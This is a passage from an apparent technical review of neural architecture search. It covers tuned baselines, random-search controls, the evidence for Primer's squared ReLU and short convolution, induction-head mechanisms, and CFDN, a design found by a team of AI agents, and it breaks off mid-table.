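In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to find a recurrent cell that reached a perplexity of 64.0 on Penn Treebank, compared with 69.0 for the best published LSTM of similar size. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the discovered cell, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, a hand-made rival. For each design, an automatic tuner chose the learning rate, several dropout rates and a few other settings. All the retuned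 models in the table have 24 million parameters. Wikitext-2 is a collection of text about twice the size of Penn Treebank.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Searched cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |

Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the searched cell by only 4.3, which reversed their order. Melis and colleagues think the newer designs gained less because their inventors had already tuned them. Zoph and Le, for example, had run a grid search over the settings.

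The LSTM's lead on Penn Treebank is small, at 1.4 points, though Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.0 is reliable. But the LSTM needed four layers to get this result, and the searched cell had only one. With one layer, the LSTM reached 59.5, which is a tie. Its lead on Wikitext-2 is clearer, at 3.9 points with one layer each. The search chose its cell based on performance on Penn Treebank, so the cell may have overfitted to that data set, although Melis and colleagues say that deeper versions would be needed to confirm this.

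Choices outside the recurrent cell mattered more than the cell did. Using separate tables of word vectors for input and output, instead of a shared one, raised the LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2. Removing one form of dropout raised it to 64.5.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently found that a well-trained ordinary LSTM could beat the more complex designs. Their LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank.

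### Random search as a baseline

A searched design may also owe less to the search method than its inventors suppose. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this by running random search in the DARTS search spaces for recurrent and image cells. Earlier papers had also compared their methods with random search, but their baselines tried very few designs. For example, the baseline in the DARTS paper tried 8 recurrent cells and 24 image cells.

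Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. Their first version trained many random cells briefly, trained the best quarter four times longer, and repeated this until a few cells had been trained for a long time. It tried more than 300 recurrent cells and 700 image cells. Their second version trained a single large network whose weights all the candidates shared, so it could score thousands of random cells without training each one.

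| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |

On Penn Treebank, DARTS beats random search by 3.7 points of perplexity, but the gap shrinks to 0.7 when random search uses early stopping and disappears when it uses shared weights. The shared-weights result depends on the random seeds, since a second search with different seeds reached a worse perplexity of 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six random searches with shared weights averaged 2.92% test error, slightly worse than DARTS. A hand-designed LSTM with tuned hyperparameters also came close to DARTS on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 56.3.

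These results are mostly evidence against the value of the search method rather than the cell. Random search still picks the best of several hundred cells, and that cell may be much better than a typical one.

### Average cells and training tricks

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed the selection as well. They compared searched cells with the *average* random cell, using eight search methods and five image data sets. For each combination, they trained eight searched and eight random designs from the same search space with the same recipe. If *A*ₘ is the mean accuracy of the searched designs and *A*ᵣ that of the random ones, the relative improvement is

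*RI* = 100 × (*A*ₘ − *A*ᵣ)/*A*ᵣ.

On CIFAR-10, the designs found by DARTS were on average 0.32% better than random ones. Across all 40 combinations of search method and data set, the average difference ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%, and in 13 of them the searched designs were worse than the random ones. Most of the methods had been developed on CIFAR-10, so their settings may not suit the other data sets.

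Yang and colleagues then varied the training recipe instead of the cell. They took eight random DARTS cells and trained them on CIFAR-10 with up to six common tricks, including hiding a square of each image, randomly dropping connections, and training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. The full set of tricks raised accuracy by more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The best of the eight random cells reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. The tricks also helped ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network.

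One of the six tricks widens the network from 36 to 50 initial channels, so training doesn't account for all of the three-point gain. A small gain from the cell can still be real when the gain from training is large. At 97% accuracy, an improvement of 0.3 points removes a tenth of the remaining errors. The problem is attributing the result to the cell when the training recipe changed too.

The DARTS space also leaves little room for a search to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random cells with one recipe. The cells' accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 96.18% to 97.56%. Retraining a cell with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, mostly plain convolutions and pooling, changed average accuracy by only 0.18 points. The two rules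 of Wan and colleagues can still pick out the better cells, but only within this narrow range.

### Separating tuning from architecture in 3,106 runs

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Edward Wijaya set out to measure the two sources of gain separately. The study uses the script-editing agent described earlier and covers English web text, proteins written as strings of amino acids, and drug-like molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as text. The starting design is a transformer with about 8.6 million parameters that already uses the squared ReLU.

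Wijaya compared four conditions:

- The full agent could change both the architecture and the hyperparameters.
- The tuning-only agent worked in the same way but had instructions not to change the architecture.
- A program drew random architectures, varying the depth, width, number of heads, activation function and type of attention, and left the hyperparameters at their defaults.
- The starting design, unchanged, got a single training run.

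Each search in the first three conditions made about 100 five-minute attempts. Each condition had three to five searches for each kind of data, and there were 3,106 training runs in all.

Let *D* be the score of the default design, *T* the average best score of the tuning-only searches and *A* that of the full agent. The scores are in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. The decomposition is

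total gain = *D* − *A*,

tuning's contribution = *D* − *T*,

architecture's contribution = *T* − *A*.

For English, the total gain is 1.1528 − 1.1228 = 0.0300. Tuning contributes 1.1528 − 1.1470 = 0.0058, or 19%, and architecture contributes 1.1470 − 1.1228 = 0.0242, or 81%.

| Data | Default (*D*) | Tuning only (*T*) | Full agent (*A*) | Random architectures | Tuning's share | Architecture's share |
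|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.1528 | 1.1470 | 1.1228 | 1.1301 | 19% | 81% |
| Molecules | 0.5961 | 0.5806 | 0.5858 | 0.5914 | 151% | −51% |
| Proteins | 3.9767 | 3.9761 | 3.9669 | 3.9707 | 6% | 94% |

The English result is clear, since the worst of the five full searches (1.1314) beat the best of the three tuning-only searches (1.1462).

For molecules, tuning alone did better than the full search, which is why its share exceeds 100%. The agent reverted any change that worsened the score, so harmful architecture changes don't explain the gap. Wijaya suggests that the default architecture was already nearly ideal for such simple data, and that the full agent therefore wasted many of its 100 attempts changing it. The evidence that tuning did better is good but weaker than the paper's summary implies. The summary gives *p* = 0.001, but in the detailed results that figure is for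 tuning's gain over the default. Tuning beat the full agent with *p* = 0.015 when the test compared progress over the whole search, but the difference in final scores was not significant (*p* = 0.246).

The protein figures are too noisy to use. One of the three tuning-only searches ended at 3.9901, worse than the default, and excluding it would raise tuning's share of the gain from 6% to 77%.

The formula adds tuning first and architecture second, and the credit each gets may depend on that order, as in any cumulative insertion study. The random architectures give a rough check because they change the architecture but not the tuning. On English they gained 0.0227, or 76% of the total, so architecture gets most of the credit in either order. On molecules they gained 0.0047 over the default, even though architecture's contribution is negative when it is added after tuning.

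The same figures make the 81% weaker evidence of discovery. Choosing the best of 100 random combinations of familiar options, with no language model involved, captured about three quarters of the gain on English. The decomposition also doesn't show which of the agent's changes produced the rest.

The study is also limited by its very small models, and its five-minute runs may favour designs that learn quickly. Wijaya checked this by training 20 molecule models for both five minutes and two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, high enough to separate good designs from bad ones but not to rank similar designs. Based on only three data sets, Wijaya recommends tuning alone for data with small vocabularies and short sequences, and a full search for data with large vocabularies and long sequences.

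### Do the discovered changes suit only their own data?

The agent's best architectures differed by type of data more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.004). Those for molecules tended to be shallow and wide, while those for English often shared a single set of keys and values among all the attention heads. These differences could mean that molecules and English need different designs.

Wijaya tested this by moving the changes to the other kinds of data. All 41 transferred with a loss of less than 1%. They included the shared keys and values, gated units in place of the squared ReLU, and a learned scale for each layer's residual link. Wijaya concludes that the architectures differ because the searches happened to try different things first, not because the data require it.

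The 1% threshold is too loose to show whether a change transfers. The full agent's gain was 2.6% of the default score on English, 1.7% on molecules and 0.25% on proteins. A change could therefore worsen the protein score by several times that gain and still count as transferring. When Wijaya moved complete architectures between datasets, they scored between 0.71% better and 0.80% worse than the architecture found for that data. The worst result came from a protein architecture on English, where a 0.80% loss is nearly a third of the search's gain.

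### Where tuning ends and architecture begins

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite result on English text. They used the autoresearch benchmark, which Wijaya's set-up is also based on. A conventional tuning program that could adjust only 14 settings improved the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, which was free to rewrite the training script, reached 0.9770.

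However, those 14 settings include the number of layers, the width, the size of the attention heads and the pattern of short and long attention windows. Wijaya counts such settings as architecture and did not let the tuning-only agent change them. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since the gain Wijaya credits to architecture and the gain Ferreira and colleagues credit to tuning may come partly from the same changes.

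The label "architecture" can also cover much more than a network's layout. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) analysed thousands of experiments in which language models designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos, and attributed 94% of the variation in performance to architecture. But Li's definition of architecture includes the choice of a pretrained network to supply the video features, and the top 100 systems all used the same one. Much of the 94% may therefore reflect what that network had learned in pretraining.

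Some recent searches do gain much more from architecture than from tuning. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) took the first working network that a language model proposed for each of six tasks and let the model tune only the training recipe. They compared this with a search over both recipe and architecture, with the same limit of 160 evaluations. The joint search did better on five of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, where a network classifies grids of four small images, recipe tuning reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while the joint search reached 11.2%.

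The first network was a weak baseline, since a standard ResNet-18 has an error of 52.9% on CIFARTile. In a second test that avoids this problem, Jeong and colleagues retrained their final designs with the training recipe of a rival search method, and the designs still beat the rival's on four of the six tasks.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) also finds that tuning alone performs much worse than an unrestricted agent on every benchmark where it compared the two. Ten of its twenty starting models had already been tuned in their original papers, so weak baselines are a less likely explanation for the gap in those cases. But the unrestricted agent could also change the loss function and the pretrained network, so the gap can't all be attributed to architecture.

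Untuned baselines can still mislead badly. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) reports that a small search over configurations improved a published physics simulation baseline by up to a factor of 100. The researchers warn against treating the improved model as the best design, because they did not tune its competitors.

A fair comparison therefore tunes each design separately, with the same budget, as Melis and colleagues did. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses the same optimizer settings for every design, which takes less compute, but those settings may suit one design better than another.

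## Later models and mechanism studies: did the two Primer changes hold up?

Primer's two changes have been in use since 2021, including in models far larger than those So and colleagues tested. The short convolution has held up better than squared ReLU. Several groups arrived at it independently, and experiments support an explanation for part of its benefit. Squared ReLU still beats plain ReLU, but a test on much larger models contradicts So and colleagues' finding that it also beats gated units. Why squaring helps remains unclear.

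### Squared ReLU since Primer

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 language models use squared ReLU, according to *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026). The small transformer that Wijaya's agents started from also uses squared ReLU, although the agents sometimes replaced the activation with a gated unit.

*ReLU² Wins* (2024) directly compares the quality of four activation functions in models of about 1.3 billion parameters, narrowing the gated layers to keep the parameter counts equal. Averaged over eight benchmarks, plain ReLU scored 48.85%, ReGLU 50.36%, squared ReLU 50.48% and SwiGLU 50.53%. Squared ReLU beat plain ReLU on all eight benchmarks. It beat SwiGLU on three and lost to it on five, so the two are effectively tied.

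An earlier paper, *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), had concluded that the choice of activation makes no significant difference to quality. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that in small models trained on artificial tasks, squared ReLU was slightly better than a smooth activation in ordinary feed-forward layers, but didn't reliably beat gated units. Using squared ReLU inside a gated unit made the unit worse. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, noise hid any difference.

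Apart from any effect on perplexity, squared ReLU can also save compute. The feed-forward layer multiplies each of the activation function's outputs by its own column of weights, so a program can skip the columns whose output is exactly zero. Squared ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, whereas SwiGLU's smooth gate almost never does. Squaring also shrinks small positive values (0.1 becomes 0.01), so a program can drop more of them with little effect. *ReLU² Wins* estimates that this sparsity could save about 56% of the compute with a performance loss of under 1%. Plain ReLU produces zeros too, which is why *ReLU Strikes Back* recommended it, but it had the lowest score of the four. The Primer search measured only how well candidates trained, so it can't have picked squared ReLU for its sparsity.

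### SwiGLU does better in a larger test

Loshchilov and Ginsburg of Nvidia compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at six model sizes. Their models follow the Nemotron 3 design, which combines attention with Mamba-2 layers (a recurrent alternative to attention) and sends each token through only some of the feed-forward units. The largest model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3.23 billion of them per token. At each size, the two versions have the same number of parameters and arithmetic operations.

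| Total parameters | Training tokens | Squared ReLU, training loss | SwiGLU, training loss | Training gap | Validation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.9946 | 1.9863 | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 1.8648 | 1.8531 | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.7573 | 1.7486 | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.6849 | 1.6732 | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.5772 | 1.5626 | 0.92% | 0.94% |
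| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.4682 | 1.4537 | 0.99% | 0.82% |

SwiGLU has the lower loss at every size. If the two were equally good, that would happen about one time in 64. The gap also tends to widen with scale, though less steadily than it appears to from the training percentages. Between 14 and 30 billion parameters, the training gap stays at 0.0146 in absolute terms, and the percentage rises only because both losses fall. The validation gap narrows over the same step. The 30-billion-parameter models were trained on most of their text at least twice, which made them worse on new text and may have made the comparison less reliable.

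A 1% gap in loss corresponds to a much larger gap in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.054. Lowering it by 1% therefore takes about (1/0.99)^(1/0.054) ≈ 1.20 times as much compute. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, so they estimate its net advantage at 15–20%. At 4 billion parameters, the same formula gives an advantage of about 10%, or 4% after allowing for the slower speed. An engineer working at that size could reasonably choose squared ReLU for its sparsity.

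In ordinary transformers with 110 million parameters, So and colleagues had found the opposite order. The two studies differ in much more than model size. In nGPT, training keeps the weight vectors and the activations passed between layers at length one. The optimizer is GatedAdam, a variant of Adam that can make larger updates to weights with very small gradients. A learned scale sets the size of the numbers that enter the activation function. Doubling this scale quadruples the output of squared ReLU but leaves the same entries at zero, whereas it changes the effective shape of SwiGLU's gate. The normalisation may therefore suit one function better than the other. The original nGPT recipe also used SwiGLU, and some of the recipe's settings may still favour that function.

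The tie in *ReLU² Wins*, at an intermediate size, is consistent with the idea that gated units do relatively better as models grow. It doesn't establish that idea, because the study also used a different architecture and training recipe from the other two. A fair test would train ordinary and normalised transformers at several sizes with both activations, and tune each version separately.

### Does the quadratic growth matter?

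Squared ReLU is a special case of ReGLU, and the output of both can grow with the square of the input, which might explain the benefit. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PowLU* that SwiGLU's output also grows this way for large positive inputs. They say this growth makes the function more expressive but also causes extreme values that destabilise training in low-precision arithmetic.

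Two experiments suggest that gated units don't need the quadratic growth. Jiang and colleagues' replacement, PowLU, grows roughly in proportion to its input when the input is large. In models that use between 26 and 368 million parameters per token, its losses are almost the same as SwiGLU's. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) tests a gate called MemGLU, which rises to a peak and then falls towards zero as its input increases. Over three pairs of training runs at each size, MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million.

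Neither study included squared ReLU, so the evidence is indirect, but it makes the behaviour at very large inputs a less likely source of the benefit. The curve at moderate inputs and the multiplication itself could still matter.

Ge and colleagues also altered SwiGLU models after training. Removing the gate's response to large positive inputs raised the loss by 0.40 at 9 million parameters and 0.96 at 30 million. Yet networks trained from the start with MemGLU did almost as well as those trained with SwiGLU. A network comes to rely on the components it was trained with, even if it could have been trained to work without them. The Primer ablations avoid this problem because So and colleagues retrained each variant.

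### Where the short convolution turned up

Short convolutions are now standard in a family of models that replace attention with a recurrent layer. The layer's memory has a fixed size, so the compute per token does not grow with the length of the text. The family includes Mamba, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which all now apply a short convolution after their input projections, much as Primer does. Two large models combine recurrent layers with attention: Qwen3-Next uses GDN, and Falcon-H1 uses Mamba-2.

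This line of work doesn't appear to come from Primer. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, traces these convolutions to H3, a recurrent design from 2022. The published GLA design had no convolution, and its developers added one to their code later.

Allen-Zhu also developed his own version, the Canon layer, independently, and learned of Primer only after releasing the first draft of the paper. The Canon layer grew out of earlier experiments in which a model averaged the last few tokens. It adds to each position a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and the three before it. Primer's filter covers three positions instead of four, replaces the original numbers instead of adding to them, and acts only on queries, keys and values. Allen-Zhu puts Canon layers in up to four places in each block, including before and inside the feed-forward layer.

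Two later, very large open models use short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin, with 535 billion, applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of their attention and feed-forward layers. The convolutions on keys and values match part of Primer's design, but this doesn't show that either team took the idea from Primer.

The evidence for the convolution is stronger because an evolutionary search, the designers of H3 and a study of artificial tasks all arrived at it independently. That would be less likely if the operation were useless. Wide adoption alone is weak evidence of a part's value, since engineers often copy a part because a successful model had it.

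### How one attention layer can do the work of two

The clearest explanation of the convolution concerns the simple skill of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token after it. For example, if a text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada" again, "Lovelace" is a good guess for the next word.

Ordinary attention can't do this easily in one layer. The final "Ada" can attend to the first "Ada", but that position contains no information about "Lovelace", because attention can't use later tokens. The "Lovelace" position contains the answer, but its key describes "Lovelace", so a query for "Ada" doesn't match it.

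Two layers solve the problem with a circuit that researchers call an induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the computation into five steps:

1. In the first layer, the position of "Lovelace" attends to the position before it.
2. It copies the information there, so it now represents "Lovelace, preceded by Ada".
3. In the second layer, the final "Ada" supplies the query. The position of "Lovelace" makes its key from the "preceded by Ada" part and its value from "Lovelace" itself.
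4. The query matches the key.
5. The second layer copies the value to the final position, and the model predicts "Lovelace".

A convolution on the keys does the first two steps before attention begins. In the simplest case, it gives all its weight to the previous position, so each position uses the key of the token before it. The table shows this for the four tokens "Ada Lovelace wrote Ada", where the last "Ada" supplies the query and a match scores 1.

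| Token | Score with its own key | Token described by the shifted key | Score with the shifted key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | none | 0 | Ada |
| Lovelace | 0 | Ada | 1 | Lovelace |
| wrote | 0 | Lovelace | 0 | wrote |
| Ada (last) | 1 | wrote | 0 | Ada |

With ordinary keys, attention goes to the two positions that hold "Ada" and retrieves "Ada". With shifted keys, it goes to the second position and retrieves "Lovelace". The values must not shift, because shifting them too would retrieve "Ada" again.

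### Experiments on the shifted key

Both theory and training runs support this account. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer one needs to be. One layer can still solve small instances. When Allen-Zhu trained models to recall tokens from sequences of 500, a single layer needed at least 128 numbers per position, while two layers, or one layer with Canon, succeeded with 16.

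In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) added only four learned numbers to each attention head, two to mix each key with the previous one and two to do the same for values. They proved that one such layer can carry out the induction task exactly. In training, an ordinary one-layer model struggled with the task, while one layer with shifting learned it perfectly and much faster than two ordinary layers did.

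Xu and colleagues also ran a control in which the model had to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences. This task requires no search through the earlier text, and shifting neither helped nor hurt. In these small tests, then, shifting helped only when the model had to look things up in the text. They also report that shifting improved performance or sped up learning in larger language models, with up to 19 billion parameters.

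Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, tested where the convolution has to go. In their task, the model reads a list of key–value pairs and then has to give the values that go with several of the keys. A single attention layer got 2% right. Adding a convolution to the layer's queries left accuracy at 2%, but adding one to its keys raised it to 99%. The account predicts this, because changing the query doesn't add information about what came before "Lovelace" to the key at that position.

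A convolution on the values alone also reached 99%, which is harder to explain. If the filter uses only the current and earlier tokens, the value at the first "Ada" can't contain "Lovelace". A filter that also used the next token would explain the result, but Primer's filter can't do that, so the result on keys is more likely to apply to Primer.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had earlier tested whether the same shortcut matters in models trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found that models acquire induction heads abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They then built the previous-token step directly into attention, a change they called a "smeared key". One-layer models gained an ability to learn from earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey,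 explains that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it, whereas the smeared key changes how easily the circuit can form and so tests whether its formation causes the ability.

The evidence from recurrent models is mixed. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that even a very simple recurrent layer can solve the recall task with one short convolution, and notes that removing the convolution from recurrent language models badly hurts them. Okpekpe and Orvieto, however, found that Mamba can do well at recall without its convolution. They also found that Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates, which an earlier study missed because it tested a coarser set of values. A researcher using that set could easily have mistaken poor tuning for a weakness in the architecture.

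### The gain is larger than recall can explain

In experiments published in 2025, Allen-Zhu found that the convolution helped much more than it would if it only replaced the first layer of an induction head. That replacement should save about one layer, a modest benefit in a 12-layer network.

In one of the artificial tasks, the model gets a shuffled list of links, such as "*a* leads to *b*", and must say which item you reach from a given start after *k* links, without writing down the steps in between. In one version, ordinary transformers scored close to zero at four links, while those with Canon layers scored above 50% at eight. In a harder version, Canon layers still helped a great deal, although each link spans 10 to 14 tokens and a four-token filter can't cover a whole link.

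Two further results suggest that recall is not the whole explanation. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the gain. In some cases, the learning curves for a single link were almost identical with and without Canon, even though Canon greatly improved performance on longer chains.

Allen-Zhu proposes that the extra connections help training itself. A model learns short chains first and builds longer ones on them, so its lower layers must keep adjusting to suit the higher ones. Ordinary residual links carry these corrections down through the layers at a single position, while Canon layers also carry them back to neighbouring positions. If this is right, an ordinary transformer could eventually learn the same chains but would take longer. The theory fits the learning curves, but it has less direct support than the account of recall because no experiment has yet blocked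 the backward corrections while leaving the forward flow of information intact.

Allen-Zhu compared Canon with a version close to Primer's convolution and found that Canon layers outside the attention projections did much better. Even fixed, random mixing weights gave large gains. Primer's benefit may therefore come from mixing neighbouring tokens in general, with its convolution on queries, keys and values as just one way to do it. So and colleagues had rated squared ReLU as Primer's most effective change, but on Allen-Zhu's tasks its effect was negligible next to Canon's. Evidently, the changes that most improve perplexity on short sentences are not always those that most improve accuracy on long chains.

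### From no visible gain to a 30% saving

Canon's benefit was hard to see at first in models trained on real text. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, its effect on standard benchmarks was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds, which reached four percentage points on one test.

In the 2026 study, Allen-Zhu trained ordinary and Canon transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, using two learning rates for each version. In all four settings, the worst Canon run had a higher benchmark average than the best ordinary run. At 8 billion parameters, Canon raised the average from 66.9 to 67.7, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6 to 62.4. The Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens.

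The saving in training time is smaller than the saving in tokens, because Canon slows each step. The first implementation slowed steps by about 13%, so a 30% saving in tokens became roughly 20% in time. A later implementation cuts the slowdown to 2–3%.

This is good evidence that mixing neighbouring tokens helps large models, but it isn't a test of Primer's convolution alone. The Canon models have filters in four places and also use less rotary position encoding, which gives attention information about the distance between tokens. The study doesn't test these two changes separately at this scale. It's also unclear why the gain became visible, because the new runs used both more and better text than the earlier ones.

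### Two parts that may do the same job

The 2026 study also shows that a part's apparent value can depend on the baseline. GLA and GDN differ mainly in how they update their memory. GLA lets old information fade and adds the new. GDN reads what its memory already returns for the current key, then writes only the correction, a method called the delta rule. Allen-Zhu gave improved versions of both the same memory size and division of parameters. Both already had one short convolution, and some versions had three extra Canon layers per block. The table gives their average benchmark scores.

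| Parameters | GLA | GDN | GLA with Canon | GDN with Canon | Gain from delta rule without Canon | Gain from delta rule with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The delta rule looks useful at every model size when Canon is absent, but adding Canon nearly eliminates its advantage. This resembles the earlier example of two interchangeable changes, where whichever one a researcher adds first appears responsible for the gain. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of what the delta rule contributes on these benchmarks may be short-range mixing, which Canon provides more simply. The two versions with Canon also have nearly identical training losses. The overlap may not be complete, since GDN keeps a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters.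 Differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

Even identical scores wouldn't prove that the delta rule and Canon work the same way. In Ge and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models, the losses of SwiGLU and MemGLU differed by about 0.1%, but large positive inputs supplied 51% of the gate's output in SwiGLU, measured by its squared size, and only 8% in MemGLU. Comparing losses can show that one part can replace another, but finding out whether they work the same way requires looking at what each trained network computes.

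## Search records: designs found by language models

To find out what the Primer search had changed, So and colleagues compared its 55-line program with the 39-line seed, and they had to guess why the search kept some of the changes. Searches run by language models leave fuller records. The system in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), for example, stores each design's code and results with a written motivation and analysis. Some systems also record which earlier design each new one came from.

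In the searches below, the language models' written reasons for their designs are not reliable enough to replace ablations, but the search records make ablations much easier to plan.

### Sixteen agents and 63 trained designs

Yujian Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a team of 16 agents to improve a recurrent layer that replaces attention with a fixed-size memory. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had a briefing of about 2,000 words on a different scientific perspective, such as Bayesian filtering, cache policies or streaming algorithms. Only one briefing was specifically about linear attention.

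The search made 80 attempts. For each one, a selection rule picked an agent. The rule favoured agents whose recent designs had beaten the team's best, but also gave turns to agents with fewer attempts. The agent proposed a change, explained why it should help, and named a result that would count against it. One reviewing agent checked the mathematics and the compute required, and another judged the novelty and value. A separate agent then wrote the code. Seventeen attempts were rejected or failed, and the system trained and scored the remaining 63 designs.

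The agents could change only what the layer's memory stores and how the layer updates and reads it. The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), an extension of Gated DeltaNet with separate gates for erasing and writing. Every candidate had about 150 million parameters and the same training compute. The search score averaged the improvement over GDN2 on language modelling, common-sense questions, and retrieval of facts hidden in long texts. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), came from the 68th attempt.

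### How Context-First DeltaNet updates its memory

GDN2 keeps its memory in a matrix and corrects it with the delta rule, writing only what the matrix fails to predict. CFDN adds a vector that contributes the same amount to every answer, whatever the query. The vector is meant to hold information that many queries share, and the matrix holds what is specific to each key. For each token, the layer works as follows:

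1. The matrix fades slightly. The vector does not.
2. The matrix and the vector jointly predict the token's value, and the layer computes the error, *δ*.
3. The layer corrects the vector by adding *cδ*/*κ* to it, where *c* is a learned weight and *κ* a normalising factor.
4. The layer recomputes the error with the corrected vector.
5. The layer corrects the matrix, using only the error that remains.

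The remaining error is (1 − *c*²*β*/*κ*)*δ*, where *β* is the average of the erase gates and lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues describe this order, vector first and matrix second, as the defining change. They say it gives shared information priority and leaves the matrix to store whatever the vector doesn't capture.

This priority appears slight, at least when training begins, when *c*² is 1/128 and *κ* is 1. The table compares the two orders for an error of 1 and every erase gate at 0.5, assuming that the layer recomputes the error between the two corrections in both cases.

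| Order | Error used to correct the vector | Change in the vector | Error used to correct the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector first | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.996 |
| Matrix first | 0.504 | 0.045 | 1.000 |

Updating the vector first barely affects the matrix, but it nearly doubles the correction to the vector. The benefit might therefore come from the vector learning faster rather than from giving shared information priority. During training, however, *c*² can grow to almost 1/8, and the vector's correction could then remove up to about 16% of the error before it reaches the matrix. A version that updates the matrix first but doubles the vector's step would help separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing one.

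### The lineage as an insertion study

Liu and colleagues trace CFDN through the work of four agents:

1. The agent briefed on linear attention added the vector, building on a published design with a similar memory.
2. Another agent added a learned origin to each head, so that the matrix stores and looks up each key by its difference from the origin.
3. An agent briefed on adaptive filtering added the factor *κ*. Subtracting the origin changes the length of the keys, and *κ* compensates for the effect on the corrections.
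4. The next version updated the matrix before the vector. Perplexity improved, but common-sense and retrieval scores fell.
5. An agent briefed on predictive representations used this result to reconsider which memory should absorb the error first, and reversed the order. This produced CFDN.

This record is close to a cumulative insertion study, produced as a by-product of the search. It provides a short list of changes to test and a trained model at each stage. The last two versions are especially useful because, as described, they differ only in the order of the two corrections. But each version was trained only once, so the smaller effects are uncertain, and the measured effect of each change depends on when the agents added it.

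The equations also show that some of the changes have no effect alone. If the origin is zero, *κ* is always 1, so the normalisation does nothing in a design without an origin. The order of the corrections has no effect without a vector. An ordinary insertion study would therefore score both changes at zero, however much they contribute to the finished design. A sensible first reduction would keep the vector and the vector-first order and drop the origin and *κ*.

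Liu and colleagues report no ablation of CFDN's parts in the main text or appendices. Their ablations remove parts of the team of agents that ran the search. The best search score fell from 1.04 to 0.54 when the agents had no scientific briefings, to 0.56 when they kept no private notes between attempts, and to 0.76 when they took equal turns. These results come from one search each and are evidence about how to organise a search, not about which parts of CFDN produce its gain.

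### A large retrieval gain that mostly disappeared

The next table compares CFDN with its seed at the size used in the search and at 1.3 billion parameters. WikiText and LAMBADA are text collections, and the other rows give accuracy in percent.

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
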